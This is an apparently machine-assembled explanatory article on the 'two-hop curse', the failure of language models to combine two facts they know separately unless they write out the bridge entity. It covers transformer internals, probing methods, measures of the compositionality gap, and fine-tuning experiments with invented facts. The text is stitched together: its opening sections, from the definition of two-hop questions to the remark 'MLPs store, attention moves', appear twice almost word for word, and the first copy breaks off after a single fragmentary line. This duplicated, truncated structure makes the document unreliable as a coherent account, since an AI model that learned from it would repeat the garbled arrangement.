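# The two-hop curse: why language models often fail to combine facts they know separately

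## Two-hop questions and how a language model recalls a fact

A two-hop question requires two facts, the first of which supplies the subject of the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), a study of what happens inside a language model as it works on such questions, gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which the model has to complete. John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, often complete a separate sentence about each fact correctly but still get the combined sentence wrong, unless they write "John Lennon" before answering.

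Each of the two facts is a one-hop fact (or atomic fact): a single association of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). The song is the head entity, $e_1$. Lennon is the bridge entity, $e_2$, which the question never names. Yoko Ono is the answer entity, $e_3$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, treat a relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another. With $r_1$ for "performer" and $r_2$ for "spouse", the task becomes

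$$r_1(e_1)=e_2,\qquad r_2(e_2)=e_3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_2(r_1(e_1))=e_3.$$

The first hop is the recall of $e_2$ from $e_1$, and the second hop is the recall of $e_3$ from $e_2$. English puts the relations in the opposite order: "spouse" comes first in the sentence and applies last. (The function notation is a slight idealisation. Lennon married twice.)

A model can get to Yoko Ono by writing out intermediate steps before its answer (chain of thought) or by combining the two stored facts without first writing the bridge (latent composition). Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that models can answer the "Imagine" question step by step but frequently fail when they must answer immediately. Small recent models still show this gap. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three of them together missed only one single-hop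 question, but each got only 11 or 12 of 20 combined questions right. A typical error was to give the bridge itself, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a fixed sequence of layers. Llama 2 13B, one of the models that Biran and colleagues studied, has 40 layers, and Llama 3 70B has 80.

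The vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$. Each layer adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at "Imagine" can therefore contain information about "The spouse of the performer of", but the state at "performer" contains none about "Imagine".

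The term $m$ comes from the layer's feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. An MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Researchers often interpret it as a memory in which the first matrix responds to a pattern in the hidden state and the second adds whatever the model has associated with that pattern. According to most accounts, MLPs hold most of a model's factual knowledge.

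After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into the output distribution, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. In a standard transformer each layer has its own weights and runs once per pass. A layer can use only what lower layers computed at the same position or an earlier one, so layer 10 cannot use what layer 30 computed.

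### Four ways to look inside

The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and converts it into a ranked list of possible next tokens, using the conversion that the model normally applies only after the last layer. If "Yoko" tops the list at layer 25, the state there already points to that answer. The method works poorly in early layers, where the output is often gibberish even when the state holds useful information.

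Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed getting round this by copying the hidden state into a different prompt and having the model put it into words. Biran and colleagues used a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's hidden state with one from the "Imagine" question and checked whether the model went on to describe John Lennon. A success shows that the model can identify Lennon from that state, but not that the state held everything in the description, because the layers after the insertion can add information.

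Activation patching tests causes. In the example that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work through, one runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves an internal value, and overwrites the matching value in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that value carried information about which landmark it was. (Back-patching, a variant that Biran and colleagues devised, copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one.)

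Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another in chosen layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find where information has to pass between positions. If blocking a connection greatly lowers the probability of the right answer, that connection mattered. They blocked several neighbouring layers together because information could otherwise pass just before or after a single blocked layer.

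### How a model recalls one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence on where recall happens. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and obscured the subject by adding random noise to its embeddings. Then they restored hidden states one at a time to their original values and checked whether the model again predicted "Seattle". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only the MLP output at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

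So the MLPs do something important while the model processes the subject's name, well before it answers. Geva and colleagues traced the path from there to the output in GPT-2 and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The path has three steps, which are easiest to follow using the prompt for our second fact, "The spouse of John Lennon is".

1. Early MLP layers enrich the hidden state at the last token of the name with many attributes of the person at once. When Geva and colleagues read such states through the vocabulary, the state for "Iron Man" gave Marvel, Avenger, Tony and Stark, among others. Cancelling the early MLP updates in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words by about 88%. Cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.
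2. The relation, here "spouse", travels by attention to the last position, the token "is".
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts from the enriched state the one attribute that the relation calls for, and adds it at the last position.

Attention knockout supports the order of these steps. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced that probability by 35 to 45%, and the critical layers for those words came earlier. Step 3 also selects the correct attribute from many candidates. Before this step, that attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's state pointed to.

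I would not lean too hard on "MLPs store, attention moves", though.

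## Two-hop questions and how a language model recalls a fact

A two-hop question requires two separate facts, the first of which supplies the subject of the second. One example, written as a sentence for a language model to complete, is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can often correctly complete a separate sentence about each fact but still get the combined one wrong, unless they write "John Lennon" along the way. The "Imagine" example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which studies what happens inside a model as it works on such a question.

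Each of the two facts is a one-hop fact (or atomic fact): a single association of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). The song is the head entity, $e_1$. Lennon is the bridge entity, $e_2$, which the question never names. Yoko Ono is the answer entity, $e_3$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, treat a relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another. With $r_1$ for "performer" and $r_2$ for "spouse", the task becomes

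$$r_1(e_1)=e_2,\qquad r_2(e_2)=e_3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_2(r_1(e_1))=e_3.$$

The first hop is the recall of $e_2$ from $e_1$, and the second hop is the recall of $e_3$ from $e_2$. English puts the relations in the opposite order: "spouse" comes first in the sentence and applies last. (The function notation is a slight idealisation. Lennon married twice.)

A model can get to Yoko Ono by writing out intermediate steps before its answer (chain of thought) or by combining the two stored facts without writing the bridge first (latent composition). Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that models can answer the "Imagine" question step by step but frequently fail when they must answer at once. Small recent models still show this gap. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three of them together missed only one single-hop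 question, yet each got only 11 or 12 of 20 combined questions right. A typical error was to give the bridge itself, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through layers in a fixed order. Llama 2 13B, one of the models Biran and colleagues studied, has 40 layers, and Llama 3 70B has 80.

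The vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$. Each layer adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at "Imagine" can therefore contain information about "The spouse of the performer of", but the state at "performer" contains nothing about "Imagine".

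The term $m$ comes from the layer's feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. An MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Researchers often interpret it as a memory in which the first matrix responds to a pattern in the hidden state and the second adds information associated with that pattern. According to most accounts, MLPs store the bulk of a model's factual knowledge.

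After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into the output distribution, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once per pass. The layers run in order, so layer 30 can use what layer 10 computed, but not the reverse.

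### Four ways to look inside

The logit lens takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and converts it into a ranked list of tokens, using the conversion that the model itself applies only after the last layer. If "Yoko" is at the top of the list at layer 25, the state there already points to that answer. In early layers, the list is often gibberish even when the state holds useful information.

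Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed copying the hidden state into a different prompt and having the model put it into words. Biran and colleagues used a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's state with one from the two-hop question and checked whether the model then described the bridge entity. A success shows that the model can identify Lennon from the copied state, but some of the description may come from information added by the layers after the insertion.

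Activation patching tests causes. In the example that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work through, one runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves an internal value, and overwrites the matching value in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that value carried information about the landmark. (Back-patching, a variant that Biran and colleagues devised, copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one.)

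Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another in chosen layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find where information has to move between positions. If blocking a route makes the right answer much less probable, that route mattered. They block several neighbouring layers together because information could otherwise move between the positions in the layers just before or after a single blocked layer.

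### How a model recalls one fact

Much of the evidence on where recall happens goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's embeddings to make the right answer less likely. Then they restored hidden states to their original values one at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

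So the MLPs do something important at the subject's name, well before the position where the answer has to appear. Geva and colleagues worked out the path from there to the output in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Applied to "The spouse of John Lennon is", it runs like this:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the hidden state at the last token of the name with many attributes of the person at once. When Geva and colleagues projected such states onto the vocabulary, the state for "Iron Man" gave Marvel, Avenger, Tony and Stark, among others. Cancelling the early MLP updates in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words by about 88%. Cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.
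2. The relation, here "spouse", travels by attention to the last position, the token "is".
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts from the enriched state the one attribute that the relation calls for, and adds it at the last position.

Attention knockout supports this order. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words reduced that probability by 35 to 45%, and the critical layers for those words came earlier. The extraction in step 3 also matters, because before it the correct attribute ranked on average only about 1,000th among the tokens that the subject's state pointed to.

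"MLPs store, attention moves" is still too simple. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the attribute. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, report that in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. Where recall happens seems more consistent across models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds the same two active sites in every language model it tests, early layers at the entity's tokens and middle-to-late layers at the last token. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise recent work as showing several mechanisms whose contributions add up. A fact is probably spread across several layers and components, and "the layer where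 the fact is" is shorthand for where most of the effect lies.

### What a second recall would require

In the full question, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the first hop looks much like ordinary recall. At the token "Imagine", early layers add attributes of the song to the state, including its performer. Biran and colleagues could often decode this bridge entity from that position in the early layers.

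The second hop is harder because the text contains no token for John Lennon. In the one-hop question, Lennon's name is in the input, so every layer can add what it stores about him. In the two-hop question, "John Lennon" first appears in a hidden state somewhere in the middle layers. If that happens at layer 12, only layers 13 and up can still supply his spouse at that position. Balesni and colleagues state that the model must store the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If a model recalls the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 and Lennon's spouse in layer 10, it identifies Lennon too late to use the spouse fact, and it needs another copy of that fact in a later layer.

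Having the fact in a late enough layer may not be enough either. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained small transformers on invented facts and arrived at conditions under which composition extends to entities that never served as bridges in training. One condition is that both hops use the same computation that the model uses to recall single facts. A standard transformer doesn't meet this condition, because its upper and lower layers have different weights and must learn each fact separately. Another is that the bridge enters the second hop as its token embedding, the form in which the entity appears in ordinary text. A hidden state at "Imagine" that contains some information about Lennon is a different vector from the one the model gets on reading "John Lennon", and a layer that responds to the name may not respond to that hidden state.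 These models had under 7 million parameters and a vocabulary of about a thousand entities, so the conditions are a hypothesis about large models. They do identify two separate ways composition could fail. The later layers may lack the fact, or they may contain it but receive the bridge in a form that doesn't trigger it.

All this assumes that the model works through the hops in order, but it might instead have learned "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation. Liu and colleagues found that on three-hop and four-hop questions, the final answer often becomes decodable at an earlier layer than the bridges do, which is hard to reconcile with a strict hop-by-hop account. They did not see this on two-hop questions, so a sequential account remains a reasonable starting point for "Imagine".

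### Why writing "John Lennon" removes the difficulty

Suppose the model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is". Each token it writes joins the input of the next forward pass, so "John Lennon" now enters as tokens at the first layer and passes through the whole stack, including the early layers that do most of the enrichment. The model then has only a one-hop question to answer. It needs just one copy of the spouse fact, at any depth, and the bridge entity has the same form as when the model learned that fact.

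In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note that the chain of thought is the only channel from later layers of a transformer back to earlier ones. They also give an upper bound on the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out without passing through a token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from about 4,500 operations at 1 billion parameters to about 11,700 at 27 billion. These bounds reveal little about how much of that depth a trained model uses, but they make a shortage of steps an unlikely reason for failing at two lookups.

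Complexity theory supports the same conclusion. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems without written steps, and that with $T$ written steps it can solve anything a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can. Those limits apply to problems that need more serial steps as the input grows. A two-hop question always needs two lookups, and the theorem doesn't rule out doing both in one pass. The trouble with "Imagine" must come from how the model has arranged its knowledge across the layers, or from what training has taught it to do with that knowledge.

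### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on selected material, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Both change the model's weights. Researchers who study two-hop questions use natural facts, which the model learned in pretraining, and synthetic facts, which the researchers invent and teach by fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues, for example, taught models that a character named Russ is married to one named Hay, and that Hay was born in the city of Showing.

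A fact can also be stated in the prompt, where attention can copy it, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it from its weights. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two invented facts without a chain of thought when both were in the same prompt. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models can still fail when the prompt contains the facts they need. It tested pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompts gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The layer in which a model stores a fact cannot explain this failure, because the models didn't need to retrieve any of these facts from their weights.

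Natural facts bring a different complication because they may appear together in pretraining text. Many pages about John Lennon, for example, mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. A model that has linked the song directly to her can complete the sentence without recalling Lennon. A correct answer alone does not show whether the model used such a shortcut.

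## Measuring the compositionality gap on real-world facts

Suppose a researcher asks a model 250 two-hop questions and, separately, for the two facts behind each one. The model gets both facts right for 100 of the questions, and it answers 60 of those 100 questions correctly. Its compositionality gap is the share of the 100 that it gets wrong:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{both facts right, two-hop question wrong}}{\text{both facts right}}=\frac{100-60}{100}=40\%.$$

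The other 150 questions do not count, because a model that cannot name the performer of "Imagine" cannot combine that fact with another one. Suppose the model still answers 15 of these 150 correctly. Its overall score is then 75 out of 250, or 30%, which is a poor guide to how well it combines facts. The model got those 15 right while apparently lacking one of the facts that the question requires, and whatever produced them may also have produced some of the other 60 correct answers.

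Press, Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). Most questions in their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, depend on the country where a famous person was born, and the rest depend on the person's year of birth. For example, a country question might ask for the telephone calling code of a singer's country of birth. Hardly anyone has written a sentence linking a particular singer to a calling code, so a model should need to know both where the singer was born and that country's code. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, reused 6,547 of the country questions, which have 117 different countries as bridges.

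Press and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 models consistently failed two-hop questions whose separate facts they knew, and that the gap did not shrink in larger models, as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) recount in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* Larger models could still answer more questions, because the gap is the share they fail among questions whose separate facts they know. A model that knows both facts for 200 questions and answers 120 of them correctly has a gap of 40%, the same as a model that knows both facts for 100 and answers 60.

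Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found the gap in newer models too, although it was smaller in the larger ones. They used 18 tasks, some about facts and others about arithmetic, translation or spelling. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed on 20 to 100% of the examples for which it could do each step separately. One task was to give the birth year of a song's artist. The model got both separate facts and the combined answer right for fewer than ten of the 958 songs. The prompts made the task harder than an ordinary question would, because the model had to infer the connection from ten example pairs, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" and "1935".

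Written steps narrow the gap but do not always close it. On four of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, compared with 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons in writing before it answers. For models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the gap was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. Only two of the four tasks were factual, and a limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens may have cut some attempts short.

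### When a fact counts as known

The gap's denominator depends on a judgement about which facts the model knows, and one correct answer is weak evidence that it knows a fact. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, argue that the usual measurement mixes two kinds of failure, since the model may be unable to combine the facts or may not know one of them reliably. They therefore counted a fact as known only if the model also answered correctly and consistently when they reworded the question.

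In the invented example, suppose that the model does not reliably know a fact needed for 20 of the 100 questions, and that 12 of the 40 failures are among those 20. Excluding those questions leaves 28 failures in 80, a gap of 35% rather than 40%. Yu and colleagues found corrections of about this size. Their stricter test excluded 15 to 44% of the cases that the usual one admits and lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Their questions were about dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. Comparing two dates differs from following a chain through a bridge entity, so these figures are only a rough guide to how inflated the gap is on two-hop questions.

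Many failures remained after the correction. Three of the models answered 88 to 90% of single-fact questions correctly, but their failure rates on questions that needed two facts were 0%, 12% and 47%. Each of these rates is based on only 17 to 25 questions, but differences in what the models knew do not easily explain such a wide spread.

Wording also affects the numerator. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Qwen3-1.7B knew both facts behind all 20 combined questions. It answered 12 correctly in one wording and 14 in another, which gives gaps of 40% and 30%. Gemma-3-1B, which also knew all the facts, answered 11 correctly in each wording, but only nine questions correctly in both. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means very little if it was measured with a single phrasing on a small set of questions.

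### Right answers that skip the bridge

The 60 correct answers in the invented example are harder to interpret than the 40 wrong ones. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is also American, and a model may have linked her directly to the United States, just as it may have linked "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. It could then answer without recalling 1984. It could even ignore her name and guess, since the United States is a likely answer to almost any question that asks for a country.

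Biran and colleagues tried to catch both shortcuts by removing parts of the question. They started with 82,020 two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For the "Imagine" question, they gave each model two damaged versions:

- "The spouse of the performer is", which leaves out the song. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it may simply be naming a famous spouse.
- "The spouse of Imagine is", which leaves out the relation between the song and Lennon. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it may have a direct link from the song to her.

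They dropped the question for any model that answered either version correctly, which removed 10 to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

The method is easy to run and needs no access to training data, but it can err in both directions. A model might complete "The spouse of Imagine is" by inferring that the sentence must mean the song's performer, in which case the filter discards a real composition. The filter can also keep cases that involve no composition, because Biran and colleagues checked only each model's top answer. If a model ranks Yoko Ono second for the damaged prompt, the case passes, yet restoring the missing words may be enough to move her into first place. A model may also have memorised the entire phrase "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", which neither damaged version would reveal.

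Models can also answer two-hop questions directly without relying on memorised phrases. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the bridge in the middle layers of Llama 3 3B when it answered correctly. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish word. But it could give the birth year of a film's director with no detectable sign of the director. The logit lens can miss things, but Patchscopes and an intervention on the hidden states gave similar results.

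They found a partial explanation in the geometry of the embeddings. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the embedding of the input brings it close to the vector for the answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the bridge ($r^2=0.65$). So a model may go straight from film to year using a general rule that works for many films, even if it has never read about a particular film and its year together. A search for pages that mention both would not find this shortcut.

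A model can also use both routes. According to Balesni and colleagues, researchers who traced the computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found some circuits that composed two facts and others that took a shortcut to the answer. A particular correct answer from such a model may therefore come partly from composition and partly from a shortcut.

### An evaluation without shortcuts

To rule out shortcuts from the training data, Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and excluded questions whose head and answer entities might have appeared together during training. This rule excludes the Johansson question. It is deliberately strict, because two names can appear in the same document without a model learning any link between them. That strictness makes a correct answer to one of the remaining questions much stronger evidence of composition.

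They also chose the relations and facts carefully and removed questions that models might guess or answer from a partial match between names. In one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples, the question is where the company that makes the Toyota Alphard has its headquarters, and the answer is the city of Toyota. A model can get this right by copying a word from the question.

Yang and colleagues used the resulting dataset, SOCRATES, to measure latent composability. This is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without a chain of thought, among those whose two facts it knows. It equals one minus the compositionality gap on questions without known shortcuts, so a latent composability of 60% corresponds to a gap of 40%.

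The best models reached a latent composability of 80% when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. These figures correspond to compositionality gaps of 20% and 95% on questions whose separate facts the models had already got right. The models did much better with a written chain of thought, so they could use the facts but couldn't reliably combine them without writing out the steps. Yang and colleagues also found that latent composition emerges during pretraining, so at least some of it needs no special training afterwards.

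A single figure for "the compositionality gap" therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. Compositional Celebrities has 17 types of question, of which 14 go through a country and three through a year of birth. If each type had the same number of questions, a model that composes 80% of the time through countries and 5% through years would score about 67%, a gap of 33%. If 14 types went through a year and three through a country, the same model would score about 18%, a gap of 82%.

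Shortcuts are another problem with the older dataset, Compositional Celebrities. Yang and colleagues found only 1,278 questions without them. (The printed total is 1,728, but the rows add up to 1,278.) The country questions alone number at least 6,547, so fewer than a fifth of the questions are free of shortcuts by this standard. Much of a high score on the full set could therefore come from links between celebrities and answers. This does not cast doubt on the failures that Press and colleagues reported, since shortcuts would, if anything, have made the gap look smaller than it was.

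### Why countries work better than years

Some of the difference seems to arise at the first hop. Yang and colleagues found that models represented the bridge internally more often for the kinds of question they composed well. A model can recall a person's birth year when asked for it directly and still not retrieve it when the question is about the Olympics. One plausible reason is that texts mention people's nationality in many contexts but their birth year mostly in biographies, so the country may be a more prominent part of what the model retrieves when it reads the name.

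A country also has the advantage that a rough representation of it may be enough. Shalev and colleagues measured how strongly the middle layers favoured each of the 117 countries in the celebrity questions, then used a linear formula to predict from those scores how strongly the model would favour each possible final answer. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the formula explained on average more than half of the variation in the final scores. For the first digit of calling codes in Llama 2 13B, it explained 86%.

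Shalev and colleagues suggest that the model carries several candidate countries forward at once and applies the second hop to all of them. If a model rates Austria as most likely for some composer, with Germany a close second, then Vienna and Berlin both get support as the capital, and Vienna can still win. This procedure would work poorly for years, because the runners-up to 1984 are presumably years like 1983 and 1985, and a slight error about the year leads to a completely different prizewinner or host. Shalev and colleagues did not test whether the candidate countries cause the final answer, and they did not study years, so this explanation of the difference between countries and years is a conjecture.

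They also found the same pattern when they asked about people who do not exist. The model had no birthplace to recall, yet it favoured certain countries and then the answers that matched them. Names must supply part of the signal, because an Italian-sounding name suggests Italy, while no name suggests a specific year such as 1984. A model might therefore also infer a real celebrity's country from the name instead of recalling it. It would still be composing, but its first step would be a guess, and a search for pages that mention both the celebrity and the answer would not detect this.

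The second hop may also be harder when it starts from a year. English has many sentences about France and its capital, currency or language, but fewer whose subject is a year on its own. People write "the 1984 Summer Olympics", so a model may have stored the host under the name of the Games. It would then have to combine the year with the event before looking up the host, which is arguably more than one step.

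Results also vary by question type when researchers examine a model's internals instead of scoring its answers. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues studied 52 types of two-hop prompt in Llama 2 models. They tested whether describing the bridge ("the singer of 'Superstition'") strengthened the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, and whether strengthening that recall brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. Both happened for about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance, but the rate varied widely by type. For up to 23% of the types, both happened more than 80% of the time, while for others the rate was barely above chance.

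None of these explanations implies that models will always be limited to 5% when the bridge is a year. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that newer models answer many questions whose bridge is a number.

### What real-world facts cannot settle

Even 4.8 billion documents only approximate a given model's training data. Most leading developers do not publish that data, so outsiders cannot check that a celebrity and an answer never appear together in it. The two may also appear together under a nickname or in another language, where a search for their usual names would miss them. Balesni and colleagues think filtering at this scale is too difficult to allow strong conclusions about memorisation. They also interpret the evidence from SOCRATES as showing that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' success without a chain of thought.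 That seems too strong for countries, where the best models still combined the facts 80% of the time after Yang and colleagues had removed the questions with known shortcuts.

Greenblatt instead wrote questions so unusual that they are unlikely to be answered anywhere in the training data. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year that is 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. To limit guessing, Greenblatt gave each kind of question many possible answers, so that always choosing the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions that work almost as names. "The 17th US president" is so often used for Andrew Johnson that a model may link the two directly, so a question that appears to need two hops may need only one. Questions like these make memorised answers improbable without requiring researchers to search the training data, but they are not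 representative of what people actually ask.

Real-world questions, however they are chosen, cannot show how a model learned the facts. Texts often combine a person's country of birth with other facts about that country, so models may compose well through countries because they saw many such combinations in pretraining. Alternatively, facts about countries may be easier to use because they occur so often. Both explanations predict similar scores, and to tell them apart, researchers must control which facts appear together in training and how often. They can do this by inventing the facts, as Balesni and colleagues did with Russ, Hay and the city of Showing.

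## The two-hop curse: facts learned in separate documents

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained language models on 693 pairs of invented facts. Each pair gives a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The researchers put the two facts in separate training documents, then asked the models where each person's spouse was born. The models could state each fact, and they could work out the answer if they wrote out their reasoning first, but when they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. The researchers named this failure the two-hop curse.

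No pretraining document links Russ to Showing, and for the couples in the test, no fine-tuning document mentions them together. If a model answers such questions correctly well above chance, it must be combining the two facts.

### What the models learned and what they could not answer

Each training document was a short question with its answer. For 450 of the couples, the models trained on both one-hop questions and on the two-hop question, once with written steps and once with a direct answer. For the other 243 couples, they trained only on the one-hop questions, and the two-hop questions served as the test. Balesni and colleagues phrased each question and answer in 30 ways so that the models would learn the fact and not just one sentence. That makes

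$$(450\times 4+243\times 2)\times 30=68{,}580$$

training examples.

A model that has seen only single facts might fail at two-hop questions because it has never practised combining facts. The 450 couples provide that practice, through 13,500 examples of two-hop questions with direct answers. The models could fit those examples by learning a general procedure (find the spouse, then find the spouse's birthplace) or by memorising 450 separate answers, but only the general procedure would help with the other 243 couples.

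The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, plus the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, for one pass through the data. The test was lenient in some respects. Every prompt included 20 worked examples, and for direct answers from Llama and Qwen the researchers allowed only words that were possible answers, so those models could not fail by formatting a reply badly. The researchers checked that a correct answer did not contain the bridge, since a model that writes "Hay" before "Showing" has used a chain of thought.

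All four models recalled the single facts and did well on questions about the 243 new couples when they wrote out the steps. None beat chance when answering directly, and Llama's accuracy was zero over three training runs. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when writing out the steps, and Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service was the cause.

The models' success with written steps shows that they know the facts, understand the phrase "Russ's spouse", and can use the second fact once the word "Hay" is in the text. The mixture of training examples also doesn't seem to explain their failure to answer directly. Balesni and colleagues retrained Llama without the written-step examples, and then on single facts alone. Both changes made its step-by-step answers worse, and its direct answers stayed at chance in every version.

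### Why the loss is stronger evidence than the score

An accuracy of zero could hide partial learning, because accuracy counts only the model's first choice. Suppose there are 243 possible cities and one model gives each a probability of about 0.4%. A second model gives the right city 5%, but always gives some wrong city 6%. The second model would score zero even though it has learned something about where Russ's spouse was born.

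The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, separates the two. For a single answer it is

$$L=-\ln p(\text{correct answer}),$$

so the first model has a loss of about 5.5 and the second a loss of about 3.0.

The loss can fall during fine-tuning even if the model isn't composing facts, because the model also learns which words are cities and which cities come up often. This lowers the loss on every question, even if the model hasn't learned whom Russ married. Balesni and colleagues therefore calculated the loss a second time with the answers shuffled, so that the question about Russ might be paired with the birthplace of somebody else's spouse. General knowledge about the cities helps equally in both cases because the shuffled list contains the same cities. The correct answers can have a lower average loss than the shuffled ones only if the model connects questions with their own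 answers.

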